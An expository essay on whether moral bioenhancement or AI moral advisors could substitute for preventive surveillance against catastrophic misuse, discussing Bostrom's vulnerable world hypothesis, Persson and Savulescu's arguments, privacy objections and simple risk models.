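# Moral Bioenhancement and AI Moral Advisors as Alternatives to Preventive Surveillance

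## What danger is preventive surveillance meant to stop?

Preventive surveillance means monitoring a whole population closely enough to stop a destructive act before it happens. The danger in this debate is catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of a technology to cause mass death or the collapse of civilisation. Several philosophers have asked whether making people morally better could lower the same risk, and they have proposed two approaches. Moral bioenhancement would use drugs, brain stimulation or genetic methods to improve people's moral motives or conduct. An AI moral advisor would help a person reason about moral questions or act on them.

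Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the fullest account of the danger. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since nobody was checking the balls' colour beforehand.

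### The hypothesis and the world it describes

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, and is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined.

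"Semi-anarchic" describes three features of the present world. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group inside their borders from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. No dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, while a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Surveillance would change how well states can police their populations, whereas moral enhancement, if it helped at all, would change motives.

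Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and adds that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Easy nukes, safe first strikes and worse global warming

A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology that makes mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups. Bostrom's example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that it had instead required only passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could have kept quiet, but others would have had the same idea. Governments could have closed physics departments or confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would still have known the method and kept the materials, and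 many cities would have been destroyed.

How easy a weapon can be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage one use does. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build a single small nuclear bomb, most cities probably survive. If the same five people need a year to make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation to last only a few years. People in this field worry more about biology than about most other technologies because a weapon that spreads by itself needs only one user to do damage on that scale.

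A Type-2a vulnerability gives states or other powerful actors strong incentives to cause mass destruction. During the Cold War, nuclear-armed submarines made it practically impossible to destroy all of an enemy's missiles at once, so neither superpower could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. In the "safe first strike" scenario, Bostrom imagines that submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whoever fires first would survive mostly intact, and each side knows that the other knows this, so fear alone could lead governments with ordinary motives to war.

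In a Type-2b vulnerability the damage comes from a very large number of people, each of whom has an incentive to do a small harm. "Worse global warming" is the example. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, ordinary driving, heating and farming might raise temperatures by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. (Bostrom also describes a Type-0 vulnerability, in which a technology devastates civilisation by sheer accident. Watching for bad intentions would do nothing about that.)

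### The apocalyptic residual

Only someone with very unusual values would choose to release a doomsday pathogen, but a Type-1 vulnerability is dangerous because it would give so many people that choice. Bostrom calls those who would release one, whatever the consequences for themselves, the "apocalyptic residual". They need not know one another or agree about anything, and their reasons might include ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion, or curiosity.

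He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion. He gives no count to support this guess, but he points out that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

Deterrence fails against members of the apocalyptic residual. A threat of punishment works on someone who would rather stay alive and free than commit the crime, and these people have, by definition, accepted the punishment. Bostrom's point holds even if the police catch every perpetrator, because the arrest comes after the city has been destroyed or the pathogen released. Preventing the attack therefore means stopping it during its preparation, which requires somebody to see the preparation.

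### Four ways to make such a world safe

Bostrom lists four ways in which a vulnerable world could become stable:

- **Restrict technological development.** Stopping all invention is hopeless and would be a disaster in its own right. Slowing the dangerous lines of research while speeding up the protective ones is more sensible, but mostly buys time.
- **Change the spread of motives**, so that fewer people want to do the destructive thing. Moral enhancement belongs here, and Bostrom expects little protection from it.
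- **Establish extremely effective preventive policing**, good enough to stop even those whom no threat can deter.
- **Establish effective global governance**, able to settle the gravest conflicts of interest between states.

He regards policing and governance together as the only general solution, but they address different problems. Preventive policing is the answer to Type-1. It is mostly unnecessary for Type-2b, since a government can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. It could even do harm for Type-2a, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. The case for watching everybody therefore rests almost entirely on the danger from an individual or small group with an easy way to kill many people. Anyone arguing that moral improvement could replace surveillance has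 to show that it would work against that danger.

Bostrom also suggests more modest first steps. Governments could run background checks on staff in certain laboratories, license amateur biology, and restrict DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers. He thinks these measures are worthwhile but partial, because each guards only against a kind of black ball that somebody has already thought of.

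### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate, to show what full preventive policing might look like. Everybody wears a tag around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones and given the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". It continuously sends encrypted video and audio to the cloud, where AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, including hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may remove the tag only in places that other sensors already cover, which in practice means most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs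 intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other software and other people monitor the officers.

Bostrom calculates that this system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. That figure illustrates how cheap monitoring might become and is not an estimate of its current cost. He thinks the system would probably pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

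Bostrom also does not think that governments can safely wait until a black ball appears. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger explain its destructive use the next, whereas a reliable monitoring system would take many years to build. One option is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", and that having such a system ready to switch on is itself a risk.

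He also warns that despots could use such powers to protect themselves from rebellion. A ruling ideology or an intolerant majority could impose itself on every part of life, and people with unpopular beliefs would have no anonymity to protect them. Even without abuse, people who believe that everything they do is recorded may become guarded and bland. If the wrong group captured a strong world government, there might be no rival government left to show a better alternative. He argues, however, that a careful system, built in calm times and requiring the consent of several independent bodies to operate, might forestall a much worse one built in a panic. He suspects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

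In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković raises a problem that Bostrom does not discuss. He points out that repression adds people to the apocalyptic residual. If surveillance drifts towards totalitarianism, it may radicalise more people, who then seem to justify more surveillance. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is thin evidence, and Ćirković gives no figures for how many people repression radicalises in this way. But the worry is reasonable, because a system that must catch every attacker is more likely to fail if it creates new ones.

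Bostrom takes no position on whether the Panopticon should be built, though many readers have thought he recommends it. In the policy summary at the head of his paper, he writes that a general defence against black balls from fields such as synthetic biology "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", but this describes only what such a defence would require. On whether the surveillance would be worth its drawbacks, he writes that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". He concludes that the hypothesis supplies one reason in favour of surveillance, about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and that this reason must be weighed with all the others.

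### Doubts about the hypothesis

The most obvious doubt is that very few people want a catastrophe. Many terrorists use violence to get something else, such as territory or a change of policy, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. Those who want destruction for its own sake are a much smaller group, and probably less competent and less well connected. They also need the knowledge and the materials. So far, people have had the means to do much more harm than they have done. Either catastrophes are harder to cause than they look, or the people who want them are not very capable, or existing precautions work better than their critics suppose. Any of these explanations weakens the case for watching everyone. But this record covers only a few decades, and the hypothesized technology does not exist yet.

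Defences against dangerous technologies also improve. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) describes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Nielsen does not claim to know which hypothesis is right, and sees a continuum of positions between them. He also observes that whether a simple recipe for ruin exists depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a new virus can start a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can produce antibodies against it. By the same logic, good vaccines, masks and air filters could close a vulnerability without preventive surveillance.

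Bostrom accepts that vulnerabilities can close in this way, but doubts that protection will always be possible or arrive in time. The attacker may need to succeed only once, in one place, while the vaccine has to reach nearly everybody at a price they can pay. This part of the dispute is about costs and speeds, which nobody can settle in general. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to something like easy nukes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance as the cure.

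### How experts rate the risk in 2026

No known technology amounts to "easy nukes". It is unclear whether AI is moving biology or hacking in that direction, but a recent survey suggests that AI experts are seriously concerned. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. One of the 24 risks was that people would deliberately use AI for cyberattacks or to develop weapons, including biological ones. On average, the experts put the chance of this causing a catastrophe within five years at more than 10 per cent, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risk.

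The survey counts an event as a catastrophe if it causes a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a bad enough cyberattack might qualify without killing anyone. Bostrom's threshold for deaths is more than a thousand times higher. Saeri and colleagues also note that the percentages summarise what experts believe, not measured frequencies.

Official assessments agree, though more cautiously. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests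 advanced models, found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete by themselves was doubling every 4.7 months. Two later models exceeded that trend, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

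People do try to get this kind of help. Jason Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) cites five cases, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic, in which users hid their country while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Hiding one's country is suspicious, but it doesn't prove an intent to destroy civilisation. Quite a few scientists also think present safeguards are good enough, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to a bioweapon", September 2026). On balance, the evidence shows that the barriers to making biological weapons are falling, but not that they are already gone, and there is very little evidence about how many people would make such weapons if they could.

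### What "morally better" means

Moral enhancement is meant to change how many people would do so, so it matters what the improvement consists in. The most careful early definition is in the philosopher Thomas Douglas's *Moral Enhancement* (2008). On his account, a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that she can reasonably expect to give her better future motives, taken as a whole, than she would otherwise have had. Motives here are the mental or neural states that lead someone to act when no opposing motive gets in the way. The change need not be biomedical, so reflection and self-discipline can count. Moral enhancement is distinct from cognitive enhancement, which improves memory, attention or reasoning.

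People disagree about which motives are good, so Douglas looks for emotions that people should feel less under nearly every moral theory. His examples are aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. Even these have exceptions, since a bystander may need a moment of aggression to stop an assault in the street.

Douglas deliberately avoids saying that the enhanced person will behave better or have a better character. He only needs better motives to show that some biomedical enhancement is morally permissible. Preventing a catastrophe is a harder test, because a drug that slightly improved everyone's motives but didn't change one determined attacker's plans would succeed by his definition without preventing the attack. That is one reason the broader term, moral bioenhancement, covers conduct as well as motives. AI moral advisors, sometimes called "artificial moral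 advisors", face the same test, though they influence a person's reasoning through advice rather than by changing brain chemistry.

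## Why did Persson and Savulescu call for moral enhancement, and was it meant to replace surveillance?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known case for moral bioenhancement, working together at Oxford. They published it in 2008, defended it against the philosopher John Harris in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), and expanded it into a book, *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They want to prevent ultimate harm, their term for making worthwhile life on Earth forever impossible.

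Persson and Savulescu argue that doing great harm is easier than doing great good, and that science keeps increasing the number of people who could cause such harm. In their view, human moral feelings suit small groups with simple tools, and moral teaching improves those feelings too slowly to keep up. They conclude that humanity should look for biological ways to speed up moral improvement, alongside the traditional ones.

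### Harming is easier than helping

Persson and Savulescu use the example of driving to show that chances to kill are far more common than chances to save. Most adults in rich countries could drive a car into a crowd today and kill several people, but few will get the chance today to save as many, because a rescuer has to come across people who are already in danger and be able to help them.

Harris called the claim "manifestly absurd" and offered vaccines as a counterexample, since a vaccine that eradicates a disease may save more people than the disease ever killed. Persson and Savulescu answer that smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, and that the World Health Organization needed ten years and access to every country to eradicate it. They argue that someone who deliberately spread a modified strain could kill as many people much faster, with less medical knowledge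 than inventing a vaccine requires.

Charity is a harder case for them. They accept that a typical person in a rich country could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most effective aid agencies. They reply that the donor relies on other people's work, and that a fair comparison would imagine equally efficient "harm" agencies and no police. The comparison seems a little contrived, since the real world has police and aid agencies but no harm agencies.

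Persson and Savulescu's better argument is that a life, like a house of cards, depends on many things at once and can collapse when one is removed. A killer therefore takes away everything good in the victim's future, while a rescuer supplies only one of the countless things that future requires. The same holds for the whole planet, since one act could end all worthwhile life but no act could guarantee that it continues forever. Harris objected that someone who kills the owner of a doomsday machine saves the world as quickly as the owner could have destroyed it. That is true, but another attacker or an asteroid could still destroy the world later.

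### More people gain the means

In the middle of the last century, a few states acquired enough nuclear weapons to destroy the world. In 2011 Persson and Savulescu expected "many more people, perhaps millions" to gain comparable power during this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. Even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to use such power, a population of billions would include some who did. The figure of millions is a guess, and they don't say how they arrived at it.

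This worry could still hold despite the long decline in violence that the psychologist Steven Pinker has documented, because the number of victims also depends on how effective the weapons are. In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out* (2012), the last chapter of their book, Persson and Savulescu accept that people kill one another less often than they used to, relative to the population. But if one attack could kill millions, a world with very few attackers might still lose more people than a violent world armed with spears.

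### Moral feelings that suit small groups

In a popular article with the same title as their book, Savulescu and Persson (2012) point out that for most of their history, humans lived in small, close-knit groups and had only primitive tools. People could affect only their immediate surroundings and the near future. The two philosophers think human moral psychology evolved to suit those conditions and has hardly changed since.

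Persson and Savulescu see several limits in human moral psychology. People care most about family and friends, and are easily suspicious of strangers. They give too much weight to the near future. Their sympathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so they can ignore the starvation of millions more easily than that of one person at the door, according to a 2012 review of *Unfit for the Future* on the philosopher Michael Hauskeller's blog. They also feel much less responsible for what they fail to prevent, or for what they do together with millions of others, than for what they personally cause.

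Persson and Savulescu most want to strengthen two dispositions, altruism and a sense of justice. They cite studies of animals and twins to show that both have a biological basis. In one study, twins played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Identical twins made similar offers and accepted similar ones, but fraternal twins did not. This suggests that genes influence people's sense of fairness, though it doesn't show that a drug could improve it.

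The evolutionary explanation is a hypothesis, but the argument doesn't depend much on it, because people neglect distant strangers and future generations whatever the origin of the habit.

### Why moral teaching falls behind

In the chapter, Persson and Savulescu argue that moral competence is more like artistic skill than mathematical knowledge. A student can learn in a few years what mathematicians took centuries to discover, and can use a calculator without understanding how it works. But people who become unusually good over a lifetime can't simply pass their moral competence on, so most of it is lost when they die, and the next generation has to start its training again.

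Persson and Savulescu distinguish moral doctrine from conduct. Doctrine has improved, since most people now reject racism and sexism in principle. But people take much longer to absorb a doctrine deeply enough for it to govern what they do, and in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s, neighbours quickly returned to mass killing. The first great moral teachers lived some 2,500 years ago, and moral progress since then has been far smaller than technological progress. Persson and Savulescu conclude that education alone will probably not improve people enough in time, and they hope that biomedical methods could help people absorb moral doctrines faster.

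This underrates how well laws and institutions preserve moral progress. Someone born in a country without slavery doesn't need to rediscover why slavery is wrong. Persson and Savulescu themselves attribute much of the fall in violent deaths since prehistoric times to states and trade, neither of which required altering human biology. Still, the moral progress preserved in a society's institutions won't restrain an attacker who rejects those institutions.

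### From a few attackers to hundreds of millions of voters

Persson and Savulescu's 2008 paper was mainly about a malevolent minority. Harris's *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) quotes its main claims, including that a huge population is bound to contain some people who want to do large-scale harm, "unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced". From this, Persson and Savulescu concluded that drugs or implants that made people cleverer would speed up science and so bring forward the day when a small group could build a weapon of mass destruction.

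Harris took them to be calling for a halt to cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement was ready. Persson and Savulescu denied this. They had said only that faster science was worse in one respect, and they thought that cognitive enhancement might help scientists find the moral kind. (Several critics, including Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, have argued that delaying the one would delay the other.)

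By 2012, Persson and Savulescu were also addressing a second problem, and the last chapter of their book that year is much more about climate change, global poverty and the voters of rich democracies than about terrorists. They observe that past societies managed to limit their use of natural resources either when they were so small that everybody knew everybody else or when a wise ruler controlled the whole territory. Neither condition holds for the Earth's atmosphere. A well-informed minority might accept sacrifices for distant strangers and future generations, but in a democracy the majority has to accept them. Moral enhancement would make voters more willing to do so, and Persson and Savulescu think it would have to reach hundreds of millions of people.

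*The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) separates dangers that come from tools built to destroy, such as nuclear and biological weapons, from those that come from apathy, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. The two kinds need different remedies. Climate change is the sum of many small harms, so a modest improvement in the average voter could help even if it left millions of people unchanged, perhaps by swinging a few elections. But a single person can release a pathogen, and that person could be someone the enhancement failed to change. In Bostrom's terms, the voters are a Type-2b problem and the lone attacker is a Type-1 problem.

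Governments can also reduce emissions without improving anybody's motives. The chapter describes a deadlock in which clean cars stay expensive until more people buy them, but few people buy them while they are expensive. Persson and Savulescu doubted that China's government would have an incentive to break it. China has since become the world's largest maker of electric cars through subsidies and industrial policy, not because Chinese drivers came to care more about future generations. Climate change is far from solved, but China's example weakens the claim that we can't solve it until people become more moral.

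The book's case for moral enhancement is therefore most plausible for a danger that preventive surveillance was never meant to address. The book adds little to the 2008 paper's discussion of the lone attacker.

### Would better reasoning be enough?

Harris thinks there are good reasons to believe that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement. He argues, for example, that racists hold false beliefs and that education has already done a great deal to correct them.

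Persson and Savulescu agree that education works against racism but say it leaves some hostile reactions in place. Their main reply is that knowing what is right doesn't ensure the motive to do it. Many people smoke even though they know it is dangerous, and Harris himself wrote that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. More knowledge is unlikely to help someone who already knows what is right and fails to do it. Persson and Savulescu also think that, in cases of paedophilia, hormonal treatment reduces the risk of offending more effectively than any cognitive enhancement could.

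Harris later said that weak-willed people need something like "stiffening the sinews", which he does not consider moral enhancement. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu reply that this can only mean strengthening a person's motivation, which is what they had proposed all along. They add that they want people to feel more sympathy when there is a reason for it, so the enhancement would work with moral judgement and not replace it. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris still distinguishes enhancement that improves morality from enhancement that only makes people more motivated to be moral. The distinction matters for catastrophic misuse because a fanatic may already be highly motivated to do what he believes is right.

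IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in the twentieth century, and Pinker suggests that better abstract thinking helped people see things from other points of view and so made them less violent. Persson and Savulescu allow that reason may have been the main force behind this progress, but they deny that reason and self-interest alone could have produced it. A purely selfish person who met an injured stranger in the wilderness might reason very well and conclude that he should rob and kill the stranger. Reason can extend sympathy from one group to another by showing that the differences between them don't matter, but it needs some sympathy to start with.

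Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, question whether anyone can pursue the two kinds of enhancement separately. They imagine a man called Derek who memorises sports statistics until he can no longer manage his relationships or make everyday decisions. Derek knows more facts than most people, but his mind isn't flourishing, because he lacks wisdom. Carter and Gordon argue that since wisdom is also a moral good, anyone who aims at real cognitive enhancement is already partly aiming at moral improvement. They conclude that cognitive enhancement is less risky than Persson and Savulescu believe.

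This is a reasonable account of what an ideal enhancement would do, but it offers little protection against a bomb-maker. A pill that improved memory and concentration without adding wisdom would still help someone build a weapon, whether or not philosophers called it an enhancement. Better reasoning could stop an attacker whose plans rest on a delusion or a false ideology, but it would probably make a nihilist more dangerous.

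### What they concede

Persson and Savulescu are modest about what biology can offer. They write that moral bioenhancement worthy of the name is "practically impossible at present", and that it may come too late to help with the problems they describe. The drugs they discuss, which act on oxytocin and serotonin, don't have precise enough effects. They think traditional moral education has a part to play, "perhaps the largest part", and that political reforms would have to support it. They also accept that nobody may ever need to use biomedical methods on a large scale, because other methods might work first. They conclude only that the danger is too serious for anyone to dismiss a possible remedy without good reason. This justifies research, but governments still have no biomedical method they could rely on today.

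They also raise what they call the bootstrapping problem, which is that the people who would have to develop moral enhancement and use it wisely are the same people who need it. These people would have to care enough about becoming better to pay for the research, and then use the results well. Persson and Savulescu don't expect the research to cost very much, so funding doesn't worry them much. They worry much more about wise use, because humans have used so many other technologies badly.

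Critics also raised this objection. Alexander Andersson (2014), then a master's student in Gothenburg, titled a guest post on an Oxford ethics blog *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*. As a general rule, that claim is too strong. People with ordinary faults often arrange to behave better, as smokers do when they buy nicotine patches, and a little improvement might make the next step easier. But they have to recognise the fault and want to correct it. Somebody planning mass murder probably doesn't, and a government that wants obedient citizens may have its own idea of what counts as moral, so the bootstrapping problem is most serious in the most dangerous cases.

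The authors answer that too much pessimism could lead people to abandon the research early. That is a fair point, but it doesn't solve the problem.

### They wanted surveillance as well

Persson and Savulescu did not mean moral enhancement to replace surveillance. In the chapter, they write that moral enhancement of any kind, traditional or biomedical, will "scarcely be enough", and they expect people will probably have to put up with "rather extensive surveillance" as well. They say that there will always be a few people who want to use powerful technology to wreak havoc, and that moral enhancement "could not realistically prevent" this.

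The surveillance they have in mind goes beyond what police use against ordinary crime. It would override some of what citizens of liberal democracies now consider their rights, above all privacy. They would also restrict what the media may publish about research that could help terrorists make weapons. Moral education would have a supporting role, for example in preventing hatred of an ethnic group after some of its members commit an attack.

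This is hard to reconcile with the 2008 argument that a large population was bound to contain would-be mass murderers unless humanity was extensively enhanced, which suggests that enough enhancement would remove them. By 2012 Persson and Savulescu no longer expected that. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because they had already told Harris that they considered moral enhancement necessary for removing the danger, but not sufficient. The change still matters because it leaves the police largely responsible for stopping lone attackers. They have not changed their minds since, and in 2016 they wrote that it is good to anticipate terror attacks and "nip them in the bud".

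They say very little in the chapter about how this surveillance should work, and don't specify who would do the watching, what would be recorded, or who would supervise the watchers. Bostrom described his Panopticon in much more detail seven years later. He doesn't recommend building it, whereas Persson and Savulescu think some expansion of surveillance is necessary.

### Is there a moral right to privacy?

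Persson and Savulescu deny that people have a moral right to privacy, which many would say such surveillance violates. They give their reasons most clearly in *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, a reply to their critic Jan Christoph Bublitz.

They define the right to privacy narrowly, as a right that other people not acquire certain true beliefs about you. They accept that somebody can violate your rights by how he acquires a belief, such as by breaking into your house or interfering with your body, or by what he does with the belief afterwards. But they deny that merely coming to know something about you wrongs you. Nobody can directly choose what to believe, and they think people have moral duties only about things under the control of their will. They do allow legal rights to privacy, which a state may create for the common good.

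Persson and Savulescu's most unusual argument against a moral right to privacy appeals to God. If people had such a right, an all-knowing God would constantly violate it and so could not be morally perfect. But the Christian idea of a God who is both all-knowing and morally perfect seems consistent, so they conclude that there is no such right. They also use the comparison with God to defend the God Machine, their imaginary computer that reads everyone's intentions and blocks only gravely wrong decisions.

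Persson and Savulescu quote two counterexamples from Bublitz. Many legal systems forbid stalking, even though a stalker may only follow and watch. It also seems wrong to stare at a woman who, through some accident, is lying naked and helpless in the street. They reply to the second example that the person staring exploits a situation he could not have created without violating her rights. They compare him to someone who spends money that a stranger transferred to his account by mistake.

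On stalking, they argue that nobody has a right not to be followed or looked at for a moment, and that the passage of time alone can't create one. But people rarely take the trouble to follow someone for long unless they are planning something the victim would not agree to. The state may therefore forbid stalking as a precaution, just as it may restrict weapon ownership.

Time may make more difference than the authors suggest. Playing loud music for a minute wrongs nobody, but playing it every night for a year might well wrong the neighbours. The explanation of why stalking is wrong also applies rather well to governments. A state that pays to record everybody presumably intends to use the recordings, and some of those recorded would not agree to that use. By the authors' own reasoning, this is a reason for legal limits.

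Bublitz also defined privacy more broadly, as a right against the unlicensed "collection and use" of private information. Persson and Savulescu reply that he is discussing something else, because their definition leaves out use. They are right, but this narrower definition makes their conclusion much less important for surveillance. A monitoring system needs cameras, searches, stored records, and officials who act on them. These are all means or uses, which Persson and Savulescu admit can violate rights. The comparison with God has the same limitation, because God needs no cameras, never misreads the evidence, and cannot be replaced by someone worse, as an elected government can.

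A reviewer on the writer Kaj Sotala's website complains that the book dismisses the moral right to privacy in only four pages. Privacy lets people do harmless things for which others might punish them, and homosexuality is the classic example. If everybody could see everything, people might also censor themselves, and once most people behaved cautiously, normal behaviour would begin to look suspicious. The reviewer suggests that the resulting unhappiness might outweigh the suffering from several nuclear terrorist attacks, but gives no figures, and the claim is difficult to believe if the alternative is an engineered pandemic that kills billions. A reviewer on Hauskeller's blog is more sympathetic to the book, but also hesitates to give up so much individual liberty.

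Persson and Savulescu could accept most of these worries without changing their theory. If legal rights to privacy depend on the common good, then discrimination, self-censorship and abuse by officials are all reasons for having such rights, and preventing mass murder is a reason to limit them. Denying a moral right to privacy removes one objection to surveillance. Whether a particular system is justified would still depend on how many attacks it stopped and how much harm it did, and Persson and Savulescu estimate neither.

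## How much would the risk fall if people became more moral?

Whether moral enhancement could replace surveillance depends partly on how much safer it would make the world. For Type-1 vulnerabilities, where individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual (the people who would destroy civilisation whatever the consequences for themselves) would plausibly reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

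Halving the number of potential attackers would sometimes cut the danger by about half. But some technologies might let one person devastate civilisation alone, and then reducing 8,000 potential attackers to 4,000, or even to ten, could leave the outcome unchanged. Other technologies would require more attackers. In the "easy nukes" scenario, each bomb destroys one city, so devastating civilisation might take a willing person in each of several hundred cities. Bostrom considers this "still a very low bar".

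Nobody can know in advance how destructive a new technology will be. Bostrom imagines one that lets an average person kill at least a million people. He suggests it may be about equally likely that the person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone. His threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths. Suppose the residual has 8,000 members, each of them attacks once, and no two attacks kill the same people. They would devastate civilisation in all five cases. Halving the residual to 4,000 would not prevent devastation in any of them, because even at one million deaths per attack, four billion people would die. Cutting it by 90 per cent, to 800, would prevent devastation only in the one-million case, where the total would be 800 million deaths.

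### Where the 5 to 10 per cent comes from

Bostrom doesn't write out a formula, but his reasoning leads to a simple one. Let N be the smallest number of attackers who could devastate civilisation with the new technology. He proposes treating N as roughly log-uniform, which means that N is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Let K be the lowest possible value of N and M the highest, and let R, the number of people in the residual, lie somewhere between them. Devastation happens if N is no larger than R, and the probability of that is

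log(R/K) / log(M/K).

If moral enhancement divides the residual by f, the probability falls by log(f) / log(M/K). Dividing this fall by the original probability gives the share of the risk that enhancement removes:

log(f) / log(R/K).

M cancels out, so we don't need to know it. If R is 8,000 people, or one in a million of the world's eight billion, and K is 1, halving the residual removes about 8 per cent of the risk. Cutting the residual by 90 per cent removes about 26 per cent of the risk, and cutting it by 99.9 per cent, which leaves eight people, removes about 77 per cent. Halving would remove 10 per cent if R were about a thousand times K, and 5 per cent if it were about a million times K, so Bostrom's range holds for many different guesses about the size of the residual.

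If anything, the formula overstates how much moral enhancement would reduce the risk. It puts the risk at zero when only one attacker is left, although one attacker might be enough. If a large share of the possible technologies need just one attacker, even the 99.9 per cent cut would remove less than 77 per cent of the risk.

A small reduction in risk could still save many lives. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a catastrophe this century were 10 per cent. Cutting that chance by 8 per cent would lower it to 9.2 per cent. With at least 1.2 billion lives at stake, this would save more than nine million lives on average. Bostrom's argument is therefore a good reason to expect most of the danger to remain, but not to abandon moral enhancement.

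### What if most attackers fail?

The calculation so far assumes that everybody in the residual carries out an attack and succeeds. Real attackers often fail, so a second model assumes that one success is enough to devastate civilisation but that each attacker has only a small probability, q, of succeeding in any year. If the attackers act independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds during the year is

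1 − exp(−Rq).

Rq is the number of successful attacks we should expect in a year. Halving R roughly halves the risk when Rq is small, but barely reduces it when Rq is large, because somebody will probably still succeed.

The table shows what share of the risk disappears as the residual shrinks from 8,000. The last three columns use the second model, with q set at one in a million, one in 8,000 and one in 1,000.

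| Cut in the residual | People left | Log-uniform model | Yearly risk starts at 0.8% | Yearly risk starts at 63% | Yearly risk starts at 99.97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7,600 | 0.6% | 5% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 8% | 50% | 38% | 2% |
| 90% | 800 | 26% | 90% | 85% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 77% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% |

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses almost the same model to ask how long a civilisation can last once many people can end it. If E people or groups have the means, and each has a yearly probability P of using them, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P) raised to the power Ey. The median survival time is about 0.7 divided by E times P. Sotos estimated E, the number of scientists who might be able to exploit a dangerous genetic technique, by counting the names that appeared on at least five papers about genetic techniques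 between 2008 and 2015. There were about 180,000. With that many capable people, a civilisation would have an even chance of lasting a century if P were about one in 26 million.

This model is pessimistic, since the weapon never fails and the first use ends civilisation. Writing papers on genetics is also very different from being able to build such a weapon. But the model shows what moral improvement could do in principle. Better motives would lower P, better defences or tighter access to materials would lower E, and halving either doubles the median survival time.

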